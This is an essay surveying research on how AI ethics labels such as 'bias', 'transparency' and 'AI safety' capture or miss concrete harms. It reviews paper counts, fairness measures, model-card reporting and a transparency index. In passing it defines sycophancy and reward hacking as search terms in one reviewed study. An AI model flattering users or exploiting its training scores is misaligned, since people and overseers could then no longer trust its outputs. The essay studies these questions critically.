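Laufer and colleagues also searched the papers for words from a dictionary of moral terms. Fairness words such as "fair", "law" and "bias" made up 53.5 percent of the 48,473 matches, while words such as "harm", "victim" and "vulnerable" made up 4.7 percent. This is a crude measure, since "fair" and "bias" are technical terms that authors repeat often, and an author can describe an eviction without using any word on the harm list. Still, the result fits the pattern in Birhane and colleagues' scores.

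Three of the five authors had long been involved in the conference's research, and they also asked other insiders for their views. They emailed 918 people and received 60 replies (6.5 percent). Thirty-six respondents answered a question about values that the field should address beyond the three in its name. Their suggestions included harm prevention, safety, solidarity and sustainability. Harm prevention is an odd addition, since one might expect it to be the reason for the other three. Respondents also rated the development of algorithms highly for intellectual merit but lower for its effect on society.

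The survey can't represent the field because it drew so few replies, all from volunteers and none from anyone who identified as conservative or libertarian. But it shows that some people whose everyday work falls under the labels can see what the labels leave out.

### "Bias" and the missing victim

The label "bias", used in research on language software, also leaves much unsaid about harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in such software to find out what their authors considered harmful, and to whom. It sorts the papers' stated motivations separately from their proposed techniques, and some papers fall into several categories.

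| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm, such as unfair refusal of a job or credit | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm, including worse performance for some groups | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

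The gap is widest in the first row, where thirty papers appealed to harms such as losing a job but only four offered a way to measure or reduce them. Authors often argued that a stereotype in a language system might later affect software that screens job applications, but then studied only the stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent moral concern in about a third of the papers. These papers often treated bias as a matter of poor performance.

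The label "racial bias" covered different events. One team reported it because word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words. Another reported it because a program that detects emotion in text scored sentences differently when they contained such names. Other researchers found that filters for toxic language rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive. The embeddings and the emotion detector misrepresent people who are written about, whereas the filters penalise the writers themselves. A fix for one of these problems won't necessarily help with the others.

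Sap and colleagues studied people who label tweets for training data. When labellers were told beforehand about possible differences in dialect, they were less likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. This added detail about the filter identifies the people affected and one way the harm arises. It also suggests that the labellers' employer could tell them about dialect before they start.

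The papers' omission of victims is partly excusable. Fifty-four of the 146 papers were about embeddings, which are components and can't cause anyone to lose a job until somebody builds them into a product. To measure job losses, a researcher would need access to an employer's system. This explains why the researchers measured something else, but it doesn't justify treating job losses as something they had studied.

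Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Their paper was cited more than 1,400 times in under five years. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, examined how researchers define "bias" in 189 papers from the past decade. They found only three that explicitly invoked Blodgett and colleagues' advice when defining the term, and 155 (82 percent) that gave no definition apart from examples or mathematics.

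That percentage is a little unfair to the papers, because 94 of the 155 relied on a mathematical definition or measure. One team, for instance, defined gender bias in image search as the normalised difference between the numbers of images of each gender. This definition is precise enough for a reader to calculate, but it doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. A model can also be biased by age in a way that protects people. Ghosh and Wilson imagine one that offers flu vaccine first to older people, who are most at risk.

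It isn't clear whether practice has improved since 2020. Ghosh and Wilson give two conflicting counts of the recent papers without a definition (94 of 155 in one place and 74 of 136 in another), and they don't give the total number of papers from those years. For two of the four groups of conferences, they screened only the first 250 Google Scholar results, so their percentages partly depend on Google's ranking.

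Eighty percent of the papers dealt with gender bias, 30 percent with bias over race or ethnicity, 21 percent with age, 19 percent with religion and 13 percent with nationality. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women. A few studies looked at caste, at people who stutter or at lesser-known dialects of Arabic and German.

Many authors said they chose gender because large labelled datasets already existed. Some called it an example and left other groups for future work. So by the researchers' own account, the immediate cause of the imbalance is the supply of data. The label "bias" could still make the imbalance harder to see. If a team tests a method only on gender and publishes it as a way to reduce "bias", a developer in India may assume that it works for caste. Neither review investigated whether people make this mistake, but it would be easy to test by giving developers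 such papers and asking which groups the method protects.

### Papers since 2021

No later study appears to have repeated Birhane and colleagues' three scales, so it is unknown whether the share of agnostic papers kept falling. The closest update comes from Silva and Oduro, who used language models to analyze the titles and abstracts of papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 papers confirmed to be about AI ethics, 78 percent mentioned harm to people or social groups.

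This figure is higher than the 60 percent of papers that weren't agnostic in the earlier study, but the two aren't comparable because Silva and Oduro counted any mention of harm to anyone, even in a single sentence, and included the big technical conferences. The two models' answers to this question agreed reasonably well (kappa 0.70).

The papers are less specific about which people are harmed. Across the collection, 254 papers focused on race, and 137 of these referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities". Seventy-seven named Black or African-diaspora communities. That count is a minimum, because the model missed phrases such as "dark-skinned patients" and could not detect groups named only in the body of a paper.

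Papers that named Black communities were also more likely to draw on data from participants (21 percent, compared with 10 percent of ethics papers overall) and on systems in actual use (19 percent, compared with 5 percent). Researchers may learn whom to name by talking to people, or they may choose to talk to communities they already care about, but we can't tell which from the abstracts.

Only 58 of the 4,226 papers were mainly about labour, including the work of preparing data, and 33 were mainly about environmental and societal impact. In 2019, Hagendorff found both subjects nearly absent from guidelines. Sociologists and environmental scientists may study them in their own journals.

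### Harms that grow by repetition

A harm can also get more attention than the evidence supports. In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) reviewed 179 documents from 2021 onwards and sorted their contents into 378 issues under 19 topics. Fairness ranked first and safety second. Accountability and responsibility still appeared, but authors often left them vague. Hagendorff also checked the sources of some of the most familiar warnings.

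Several authors warned that language models could help people create pathogens. Hagendorff traced their citations to a handful of experiments, which he thought couldn't show that the models were more helpful for this than an ordinary search engine. Repeated citation can make such a claim look better supported than it is. For example, one team might report a small experiment with caveats, a second might cite it without them, and a third might cite both. A reviewer would then count three papers that raise the risk, although only one contains any evidence. Hagendorff's own ranking of topics has the same weakness because it is based on how often they appear.

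Some repetition is normal, because overviews summarise what others have said, and at least 17 of his documents entered the review because they were overviews or taxonomies. He describes only a few examples and doesn't say what proportion of the 378 issues lack support, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

His corrections aren't all convincing either. He plays down the carbon emissions of AI models by citing a comparison in which a model emits less than a person doing the same task. But a person whose task goes to a model still heats their home and drives to the shops, so the model's emissions may add to theirs. He also considered the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks sparse, but he was writing in early 2024, before the release of today's much more capable models.

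A harm may turn out to be real even if there was little evidence for it when people first warned about it, and frequent warnings don't mean that anyone is studying it. According to Hagendorff, the risk from pathogens was widely discussed by early 2024 but had barely been tested. Counting the papers that mentioned it would have made it seem well studied.

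## What gets measured and reported under each principle

Measures of harm are better evidence of what people look for under a principle than mentions are, because a researcher can mention a harm in one sentence, but to measure it she has to decide what to count and where.

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers that propose ways to check whether an AI system follows an ethics principle. They searched two databases of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, using search terms based on the eleven principles of Jobin and colleagues. Four principles account for about 90 percent of the measures.

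| Principle | Guidelines that contain it (of 84) | Measures (of 791) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 68 | 367 |
| Transparency | 73 | 167 |
| Privacy | 47 | 112 |
| Trust | 28 | 84 |
| The other seven | 6 to 60 each | 79 in total |

How often a principle appears in guidelines is a poor predictor of how often researchers measure it. Responsibility and non-maleficence each appear in 60 guidelines, more than twice as many as trust. Yet trust has more measures than those two and five other principles combined.

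It's odd that non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm, has so few measures. Part of the reason is that researchers who measure discrimination or leaks of personal data will probably call it work on fairness or privacy. Responsibility is a different case, because who answers for an injury isn't a property of the software and so can't be found by testing a model. Hagendorff argues that guidelines favour certain principles because engineers can build fixes for them, and this explanation fits the measures even better than it fits the guidelines.

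### From component to harm

Rismani and colleagues' chain from attribute to hazard to harm also includes a component and a measure. It starts with the component, which can be the data, the model, the model's output, the interaction between a user and the output, or the full system. The measure quantifies one of the component's attributes.

For a bank's loan model, the whole chain looks like this:

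| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | The model's output |
| Attribute | How approvals are distributed across groups |
| Measure | The ratio of two groups' approval rates |
| Hazard | One group systematically gets fewer loans |
| Harm | A family can't pay the rent and loses its home |

Most research falls near the top of this table. Fifty-seven percent of the measures assess the model, 43 percent the output, 25 percent the user's interaction with the output, and 16 percent the data. (Some measures assess more than one component.) Few assess the full system, and many of those estimate energy use or emissions. A researcher can download a model and test it in an afternoon, but finding the family would require months and the bank's cooperation.

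Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone empirically tracing a component-level measure to a harm that users experienced. This is their most important result, but it covers only papers that propose measures, nearly all of them from computing. An economist's year-long study of rejected borrowers, for example, would be published elsewhere. Still, a developer who picks a fairness measure from one of these papers won't learn whether a better score would prevent any harm, or how much.

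Papers also often don't explain what result would indicate a hazard. Only 213 of the measures (26.9 percent) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that stated one discussed what the threshold should be. Most of the stated criteria concern fairness and require parity between groups or individuals. Others are too vague to apply, such as the criterion that a good explanation should be "sparse", which leaves a developer to guess how sparse. Thresholds depend on the setting, so a paper about a general method can reasonably leave them open. But someone has to set them before the method can be used to distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one, and a paper that doesn't say who should do this treats the principle thinly, even if its formula is exact.

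### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose the bank receives 100 applications from Group A and 100 from Group B, and refuses 40 in each. The demographic parity ratio compares the approval rates:

$$\frac{60/100}{60/100} = 1$$

That is a perfect score. Suppose that most people in Group A want to buy a car, and those the bank refuses put off the purchase, while many people in Group B are behind on their rent. Of the 40 people refused in each group, 2 in Group A and 20 in Group B lose their homes. The refusals were followed by ten times as many evictions in Group B, but the ratio is still 1, as it would be if nobody had lost a home.

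People rarely demand exact parity. A common rule of thumb is that the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80 percent of the other group's. The bank could therefore cut its approvals in Group B from 60 to 48 and still pass. If half of the extra 12 people it refuses lose their homes, that is six more evictions.

Counting the evictions to remedy this would be hard. The bank would have to contact people months after turning them away, and many wouldn't reply. It would also have to estimate how many would have lost their homes even with the loan, and how many would have ended up worse off with a debt they couldn't repay. But it can calculate the ratio on the day of the decision.

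Measuring hazards makes sense. Rismani and colleagues fault how people apply and interpret the measures, not the measures themselves. A ratio of 0.5 is a good reason to investigate a bank even if nobody has tracked what happened to its applicants, though it is a mistake to treat a ratio of 1 as evidence that nobody was harmed.

One-time measurements can miss harm that builds up over time. Only a few papers, all on energy and carbon, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring, and these tracked consumption through training and use. One refusal may do little damage, but five in a row from lenders that use the same software could leave a tenant with no options. A researcher who tests each decision once would find the same ratio every time.

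About 17 percent of the measures record people's own perceptions, such as whether a decision seemed fair or whether they felt the system treated them as less than human. These measures capture the experience of the people affected more directly than any ratio does, but they are easy to misread. If a bank explains its refusals more politely, applicants may rate the process as fairer even though the bank has refused the same people. Rismani and colleagues had difficulty determining which hazards and harms such ratings indicate, but warn that ignoring them could mean missing signs of real harm.

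### Harms that no measure covered

The measures cover all five types of harm in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, but some kinds of harm within those types have no measures. Interpersonal, social-system and allocative harms each account for a quarter of the measures or slightly more. None of the 231 measures for interpersonal harm concerns violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking. All 205 measures for social-system harm concern loss of information or damage to the environment, and none deals with cultural, socio-economic or political harm.

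Stalking is a revealing omission because it would fit under privacy, which has 112 measures. Most of these (63 percent) assess the data. A typical one comes from differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that published results reveal little about any one person. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be the procedure that produces the results. The procedure is private to degree $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every set of possible results $S$,

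$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one driver's presence in a carmaker's records can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. This gives drivers strong protection against someone who studies the published statistics. But it doesn't help the woman in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy whose car app had a second user, because a stalker who can log in doesn't need to infer anything from statistics. The carmaker could report a low $\varepsilon$ under "privacy" and still leave the second login open.

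We can't tell from Rismani and colleagues' evidence whether these gaps amount to neglect, because they accepted only papers that proposed a measure of adherence to one of the eleven principles. Non-maleficence is broad enough to cover almost any harm, but a criminologist who counts stalking victims, or a political scientist who estimates how bots affect an election, is unlikely to describe the work as measuring non-maleficence or publish it in a computing journal. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that some measures aren't framed around the principles. They also excluded preprints, and their database search ended nine months after ChatGPT appeared, so they mostly found measures for systems built for one purpose.

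Sorting the measures by harm also required judgement. When a measure could signal several harms, as many could, the coders followed the framing in the original paper. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures separately and agreed on an approach, and the lead author then coded most of the rest in consultation with the other researcher. Some labels match particular harms closely, with 95.5 percent of privacy measures filed under interpersonal harm, but this may partly result from the taxonomy.

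Even so, the car app shows how a label could mislead someone. An engineer who searches for ways to measure privacy will find many methods for protecting datasets and might conclude that they cover the subject, though nobody seems to have checked whether engineers do conclude this.

### What developers publish about their models

Measures published in journals protect people only if someone applies them to real products. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 sets of documents that developers published when they released a model, such as model cards and technical reports. They also examined 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders such as academics and non-profits. They scored the reporting on each of seven social impacts from 0 to 3, where 0 means no reporting on the impact, 1 means a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 means concrete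 results with little about the method, and 3 means enough detail to understand or repeat the test.

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two people scored the same item separately, they gave the same score 85 percent of the time and differed by more than a point only 4 percent of the time, which is good agreement for a scale of this kind.

| Social impact | Release reports that score above 0 | Evaluations by outsiders |
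|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The last column counts each tested model separately, so a leaderboard that ranks 40 models adds 40. Sensitive content makes up half of the outsiders' evaluations, and anyone with access to a model can test for it by prompting the model for insults.

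Labour is at the other extreme. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06 percent) mention the people who label data or moderate content, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations. Outsiders can't learn whom a company employs or what it pays them by prompting its chatbot. Researchers can interview the workers, but the collection would have excluded such a study because it doesn't evaluate a particular model.

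The percentages make the developers' reporting look more thorough than it is, because a single vague sentence is enough for a score of 1. On environmental impact, a report also gets 1 if it lists technical details from which a reader could estimate emissions, such as chip type and training time. Some of the 41 percent may therefore never mention the environment.

The headline scores, however, are unfair to developers. In the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, developers average 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. (An earlier version, with fewer outside sources, gave 0.72 and 2.62.) A developer gets a zero for every impact its release report omits, whereas an outside study is included only because it evaluates something, so the comparison mixes how often developers report with how well they do it.

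The published tables are enough to roughly separate the two. The release reports alone average about 0.55, so the 0.77 probably includes information that developers published later. Two-thirds of the scores behind the 0.55 are zeros, and the rest average about 1.7. When developers report an impact at release, their reports are therefore about one point less detailed than outsiders' reports, not two. Outsiders explain their tests better, but the larger problem is that developers usually report nothing.

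Reuel and colleagues assess what developers can test before anyone builds a product on the model, and deliberately leave out later effects on people and society, such as growing inequality. This limit is sensible because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know which bank will use it. But a developer could then get full marks on bias, a score of 3, for a careful study of stereotypes that doesn't identify anyone who lost a job or a loan because of them.

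### Whether reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report less than they used to, particularly on environmental cost and bias. They give average scores for each quarter. Weighting these by the number of models released gives the following yearly figures:

| Year | Models | All seven impacts | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
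| 2022 | 17 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Environmental reporting has fallen substantially. Bias reporting fell modestly between 2023 and 2024, while reporting on sensitive content has barely changed.

The overall average score rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, the last quarter in the data. That was the highest average since early 2024. The score for reporting on bias reached 1.09, its highest since early 2023, while the score for environmental cost fell further, to 0.18. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few thorough reports could have produced the rise. It still casts doubt on a general decline in reporting, but not on the decline in reporting on environmental cost.

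Average scores also change when the mix of companies releasing models changes, even if each company reports as it did before. Meta's reporting on bias did decline, from a score of 3 for each of its first three models in the sample to 0 or 1 for each of the next four. But it scored 3 on environmental cost for six of the seven. Google's closed Gemini models mostly scored 0 on environmental cost at release, while most of its Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, scored 1 or 2. In Reuel and colleagues' statistical analysis, open models are also associated with fuller environmental reporting, though with some uncertainty. If closed models make up more of the releases in one period than in another, the average will fall even if no company has become more secretive.

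Some information appears long after a model's release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came a year and a half after the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came roughly six to eighteen months after release. Researchers can still use these figures, but they come too late for a buyer who has already chosen a model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities. It gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their leading model and how they run the business around it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 40 for 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced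 the result.

The comparison does not fully support that title. Fifty-five of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, and only nine were the same as the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, states that the researchers made several indicators stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company could earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

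The set of companies and their participation also changed. In 2024, all 14 companies in the index submitted their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only 7 of the 13 companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched public sources for information on the others. Mistral, which didn't submit a report, lost 37 points. Meta lost 29 points even though it submitted one, so missing reports can't explain all of the drops in score.

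The best evidence of a decline is a disclosure that a company made one year and withheld the next. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the three highest scorers. Counting such reversals on unchanged indicators would show whether companies have become more secretive.

For the question of harm, the topics the index covers matter as much as the scores, because researchers used the label "transparency" to ask about particular workers and particular damage. One indicator covers how companies pay the people who produce their training data, where those people live and what protections they have. Others cover energy, carbon and water. Another covers protection for whistleblowers, which Hagendorff found in only two of the early guidelines he reviewed.

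Most companies disclose little about the resources behind their models. The average score is 9 on the 34 indicators for these resources, which include those on labour and the environment. Midjourney and Mistral scored 0, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored at most 3 each. IBM scored 95 on the index as a whole, which suggests that at least one large company can disclose this information, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than the maker of a popular chatbot.

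The seven indicators under "Impact" are less probing. Six cover which products use the model and who its users are. The seventh covers whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits, and none covers an assessment of the damage. Indicators elsewhere in the index cover risks that developers test for before release and incidents of misuse afterwards, but a company can earn every point under "Impact" without mentioning an injured person. The 2025 edition also replaced indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and lets users appeal them. The new ones cover how often it enforces its rules and how those rules vary by region.

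No 2026 edition appears to have come out yet. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, published in September 2026, Allison-Hope and Wallace asked what companies should publish, for whom, and what decisions the information might inform. They have a stake in the answer because Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, Allison-Hope advises it, and their article discusses its recommendations on disclosure. They praise Anthropic's reports on people who misuse its models. The latest report describes a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

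That is far more specific than most of what companies publish under the label. It identifies a kind of abuse, a country and a rough number of phones. But it is intended for governments, security teams and other AI companies, which can act against the abuser, rather than for the phones' owners. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and a report on outsiders who misuse a model won't cover the company's own treatment of its data workers.

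### Why the gaps exist

A gap in reporting can have at least three causes. The harm may be hard to measure, the company may find disclosure costly, or people may overlook the gap because a label makes them think the subject has been dealt with. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies, and their answers mostly concern the first two causes.

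Environmental impact is the clearest example of information that can hurt a developer if disclosed. Developers used to report it, so they know how. One interviewee from a company said, "The environment has become a touchy subject", and explained that firms don't want to look bad. Another said that companies often run an evaluation only if it helps to sell the product, affects business metrics or is a legal requirement. But developers who rent computing power may not know how much carbon its electricity produces, because some providers won't reveal where their data centres are. Under the transparency index, a developer still gets a point if it says it lacks a figure and names the company that has it.

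Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on labour mainly to a lack of reliable methods. This is only partly convincing. Measuring the psychological effects of moderating violent content does require careful research, but employers or their contractors already know the workers' wages, locations and contracts. Companies are asked to disclose those facts for the transparency index. A company that doesn't publish them is more likely to be avoiding embarrassment, or not to have thought of it, than to be waiting for a better method. One interviewee also suggested that nobody measures or hears about the workers' suffering because much of the work takes place in poorer countries.

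They give the same explanation for privacy, where it also needs qualifying. Rismani and colleagues found 112 privacy measures in papers published before most of these models existed, including measures of how much personal information an attacker can extract. Many of these measures are hard to adapt to models that generate text, but that difficulty can hardly explain why 83 percent of release reports don't contain even a vague sentence, which would have been enough for a score of 1.

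Gaps in measuring bias seem to have both technical and political causes. An academic pointed out that many stereotypes depend on context and that no tests exist for them. An interviewee from a company said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". By contrast, companies test heavily for toxic content, which another interviewee attributed to fear for their reputations. If so, companies measure the harms that would also damage their own interests. An insult from a chatbot embarrasses the company as soon as someone posts a screenshot, while an applicant who gets a slightly lower score from a hiring tool may never find out.

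These explanations are plausible but come from a small group. Reuel and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and showed them graphs of the trends before asking about the causes. People shown a decline tend to come up with reasons for it. The companies that declined to take part in the transparency index gave different reasons. One said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms serving businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

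None of the interviewees quoted by Reuel and colleagues blamed the name of a principle. This is weak evidence against the idea that labels hide the gaps, because the interviewers' examples of barriers were time, legal risk, reputation and resources, and because someone misled by a label wouldn't know it. The carmaker with an excellent $\varepsilon$ and the company with full marks for "Impact" are better candidates for cases where a label hides a gap, since a good result under a broad name could reassure people about a harm that nobody looked for. Researchers could test this by showing such results to buyers or officials and asking which harms they believe the company has checked for.

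## What research labelled "AI safety" and "AI governance" studies

"AI safety" and "AI governance" are also the names of research fields, and researchers disagree about what belongs in them. *AI safety* (2020), a count of publications, included work on fairness, privacy and ethics. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted the field to give safety more priority. A system could be safe in this sense and still harm people, for example if its operator is a landlord who wants to evict tenants.

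Silva and Oduro define safety research much more narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Any claim that safety research ignores a harm therefore depends on how the reviewer defined safety research.

### Papers from eleven institutions

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Every paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. It classes 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, which it also calls "AI governance research", although policy and governance is only one of the eight categories in that group.

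To find these papers, they searched titles and abstracts for 23 terms such as "risk", "bias" and "control". A language model then removed irrelevant papers and put each remaining paper in one category. Most of the results use fractional counts, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

The companies' safety research concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means training models to behave as people intend. Strauss and colleagues say that only university researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias. They also searched all the generative AI papers, whether or not they were about safety, for words connected with eight high-risk uses and effects:

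| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues put the totals at 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or about 6 and 4 percent. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers. Multiplying out the last column gives roughly 114 safety papers that touch one of the eight areas, about 16 percent of the 693 safety papers (counted in fractions), or slightly less if some papers match two areas. There is still a gap on this measure, but it is smaller than the headline suggests.

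They found no papers on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them.

### Words missing from the search

The published search terms for effects on behaviour cover persuasion, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) and the word "addictive". They don't include "companion", "attachment", "loneliness" or "addiction", so the search could easily miss a study of people who become dependent on a companion chatbot.

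A paper on the harm might not have been in the collection. Apart from papers on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, a paper qualified only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". A psychologist might write "chatbot" instead, and most psychologists don't work at these eleven institutions. The finding of zero papers is therefore the least secure result in the study, and it can't show that nobody was researching the harm.

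Other counts have the same problem. The medical terms include "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient" or "diagnosis". The copyright terms include "copyright violations" but not "copyright infringement", the usual claim in the lawsuits, so the total of five copyright papers is hard to trust.

The search can also overcount research on harm. A paper about predicting share prices matches "financial" even if it never mentions a risk to anyone, and only 18 percent of the finance papers were safety research. The 4 and 6 percent figures could therefore be too high or too low as measures of research on harm.

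The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable because Strauss and colleagues used the same search terms for both. Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but the ratio was about six to one on medicine and nearly seven to one on misinformation. The companies' concentration on alignment and testing doesn't depend on the search terms either, but it does depend on how the language model sorted the papers, and Strauss and colleagues don't describe any check of that sorting by human coders. Each paper could have only one category, so some work on sycophancy was counted under alignment.

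Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Either could be a cause, but counting papers can't separate their effects. Companies may also study harms without publishing the results, since they hold the records of how people use their products. A simple test of the gaps would be to repeat the search with more terms and have people read a sample of the papers that didn't match.

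### Many hazards, few people

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) dispute the idea that safety research is mostly about existential risk. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found.

They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data or corrupted images that cause a system to make mistakes. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including work on opaque systems, and the third with badly specified systems. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included direct discussion of existential risk.

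This is good evidence that the label covers a lot of practical work. But part of the variety comes from the search, since "robust" is a common word in statistics and brings in papers about noise and outliers. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the recent growth in safety research.

The categories are also nearly all hazards. An outlier can lead a scanner to miss a tumour, but a paper on outliers needn't mention a patient. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted methods of general use, so they excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow field. That rule would remove a study of one hospital's scanner, where a reader would be most likely to learn who was hurt. Their review can therefore refute the claim that safety research is only about extinction, but it provides little evidence of how well the research covers injuries.

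Silva and Oduro looked for people directly. They identified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, and found that 11 percent of the abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent for ethics papers. The share varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Safety papers | Share that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 422 | 22% |
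| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising very capable models) | 113 | 5% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 26% |
| Auditing | 13 | 46% |

Some of this difference comes from the codebook, which assigns most research on social bias to ethics and doesn't count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. An abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore score zero. But these rules can't explain the whole difference, because 37 percent of the safety abstracts described no harm of any kind.

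The evidence in these papers also comes mostly from models. Ninety-four percent of them used automated metrics, about 1 percent used data from participants, and fewer than 1 percent studied a system in actual use. A researcher studying how a model represents deception may have no reason to interview anyone, so this division of work is fair if someone else does the interviews.

### Two groups of researchers

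Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the search found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers. It also returned many irrelevant papers, so they filtered the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers.

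A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching terms came from one list. Nearly half of the papers were purely safety, nearly half were purely ethics, and 9.5 percent were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom, and reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field.

About half would have done so if the same researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, so the divide is substantial among the people the figure covers. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had published under both sets of terms. The 83.1 percent figure is exactly consistent with the separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) if the calculation included only two groups. The mixed authors, who make up more than half the network, were apparently left out or assigned to one side.

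The other evidence, on co-authorship, is weaker. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher. That is less than the 21.5 percent expected by chance but more than the 15 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethics researchers are further from each other than from safety researchers.

The word lists also affect who counts as a safety researcher. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which people in almost any technical field might use. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research. Using a narrower definition, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 percent of these as safety, 31 percent as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. The two teams agreed on 81 percent of the ethics papers, so "ethics" seems to be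 the more stable label.

### What a safety score measures

Much safety research produces benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many of these tests mostly measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a bigger model and present its better score as progress on safety.

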